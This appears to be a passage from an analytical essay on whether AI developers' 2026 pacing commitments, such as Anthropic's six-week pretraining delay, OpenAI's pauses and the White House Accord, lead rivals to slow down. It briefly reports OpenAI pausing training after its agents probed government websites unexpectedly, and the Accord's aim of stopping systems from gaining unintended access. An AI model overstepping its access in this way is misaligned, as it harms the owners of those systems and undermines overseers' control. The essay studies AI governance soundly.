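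Nobody can tell from these figures whether Anthropic's call for restraint lost it customers, since Astra was already on sale when the essay came out. Calling for an industry-wide slowdown also requires no sacrifice until somebody slows down, and a company that is losing ground has a selfish reason to call for one. Rivals who think this way will discount the warning. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk about pacing unsettled some of the smaller companies that build on both developers' models.

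In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause came two weeks after Amodei's essay, but OpenAI would probably have paused anyway, because this pause, like the one in July, was a response to an incident.

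Both companies kept releasing products. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 on the market by mid-November. Earlier that month, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which carries the "critical" cybersecurity rating that had caused alarm in August.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the audits are to be independent, the companies agreed to guard against their systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and the president planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

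The Accord is the clearest case of rivals signing up to something like a first mover's promise. Seventeen days earlier, Anthropic was the only developer offering outsiders employee-like access. According to Amodei, the Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

The matching commitments cover inspection but not pace. The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and it sets no speed limit and no penalty for violations, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The president backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day the Accord was signed.

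Companies found it harder to agree on pace. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman telling OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that it would be difficult to get every leading developer to accept one.

### Six weeks in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said the purpose was to better align the model and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely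 more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to safety-related work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic will delay training again if it has not met its own standard by January, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable.

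The AI Futures Project tried to work out how much time these steps buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results of its modelling:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
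| A 60 to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two points |

A 42-day delay thus postpones danger by about 6% of its length, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic has put off only one training run, and its researchers can keep using its computers and existing models to make progress that will benefit the later run. The less conspicuous 14-day wait postpones danger at least five times as long, because it applies to every new model and so slows AI's acceleration of AI research. That estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the policy in place, but it has promised only an experiment.

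A six-week delay to pretraining therefore gives rivals little to exploit, and the world would gain little time even if they all copied it. The delay is also hard to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a pretence after such a public statement. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could settle the question if they were allowed to publish the answer.

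### OpenAI's reply

Later on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to the same.

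Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The company regards it as the nearest thing it has to an IQ test for models. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for it, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest a consequence for a company that broke the rules.

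OpenAI did not announce a new delay to match Anthropic's. It pointed to its September pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Both companies have now held back at different times, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both acknowledge the cost. Both have asked for a common rule, but neither has offered to hold back for as long as the other does. Such an offer would be the kind of conditional commitment the models support, and antitrust law may be one reason nobody has made it.

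### A pause as a signal to China

Lifland considers Anthropic's steps helpful but far too small. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain some time and show China that the Americans were serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the Americans should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

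This conditional first move resembles that of a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model that stops first and counts on a rational rival to follow, except that here the first mover can start again. The risk depends on how long the pause is relative to the first mover's lead. If the lead is six to twelve months, pausing for a few months would use up much of it. In Gan's analysis, a follower that starts six months behind catches up with a stopped leader within a year.

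The signal would be more credible than Anthropic's because the sender would have to give up more. When one American company starts a training run six weeks late and the US president has just endorsed more data centres, a Chinese official learns very little about whether the United States would keep an agreement.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about strategy and partly about the size of the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and seems to think that slowing down at home would be enough.

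### The race to the top and its critics

In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", one company's caution attracts staff, customers and good publicity, so rivals copy it to compete. In the formal models, by contrast, a rival becomes more careful because it has less to fear from losing or more to protect. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. Anthropic also publishes its safety techniques for others to use, and it publishes risk reports, which the public can then demand from every company.

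If this is right, the first mover needs no binding commitment, because caution is already in its interest. It would also explain why safety frameworks and outside evaluation have spread more easily than delay. Job applicants can admire a company for publishing a policy that barely slows it down, but they usually want to work on the strongest models, so a company that fell a year behind for the sake of caution would have less to offer them.

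Amodei admits to a tension in the race-to-the-top theory, because a company that is ahead does more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and induces its rivals to join both. The better practices would not justify the added speed if even Anthropic's best are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top also works to some extent from second place, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits cite whatever practice they expect Anthropic to like, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to candidates.

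The theory's defenders can reply that somebody will lead in any case. A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave rough numbers for this argument. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when you develop AI quickly yourself, but only 60% when a less careful rival does, stopping alone is worse than continuing. This leaves out the possibility that rivals would slow down too. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95% (an illustrative figure), and rivals join with probability p, stopping first gives 0.95p + 0.6(1 − p), which is better than 0.8 if p is above about 57%. The argument for carrying on therefore depends on an estimate of how rivals would respond, which the record might be expected to supply.

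The 60% matters just as much, and every developer is likely to think itself the careful one. If they all make the same calculation on that assumption, they will all race.

### Why the dates do not settle the cause

In several cases, one company acted and another did something similar soon afterwards, but each time something other than the first company's action could explain the second's.

| First step | What rivals did next | Another possible cause |
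|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months | The British government asked developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Anthropic saw no need to pause, but called for a slower pace in September | The Hugging Face attack, and a former Anthropic researcher's public warnings |
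| Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, September 2026 | Six companies accepted audits in the Accord | The White House brought the companies together |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | OpenAI proposed limits on the same day, without a new delay | OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits the week before |

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest common shock. It alarmed both companies at once, and similar but milder incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, so both would have become more careful even if neither had watched the other. Public pressure also affected both companies. By mid-September 2026, resignations and warnings from former staff had made AI risk a general concern, and a chief executive who ignored it would have looked reckless.

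Some of the similarity between developers' written commitments is due to law. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. A framework published since then is weak evidence that a company was following a rival. Steps taken for commercial reasons can also look like restraint. The week that Altman discussed a pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much of its computing power.

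Two episodes are more informative because the first mover and its rivals acted differently. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. If that promise had been keeping OpenAI cautious, OpenAI should have become less cautious afterwards, but six months later it paused its own training. In August Anthropic declined to match the pause its closest rival had already begun, because it judged its own safeguards to be sufficient. Both cases suggest that a developer slows down when it is worried about its own systems. Neither tests a conditional offer, because no leading developer has yet promised to slow by a stated amount if a named rival does the same.
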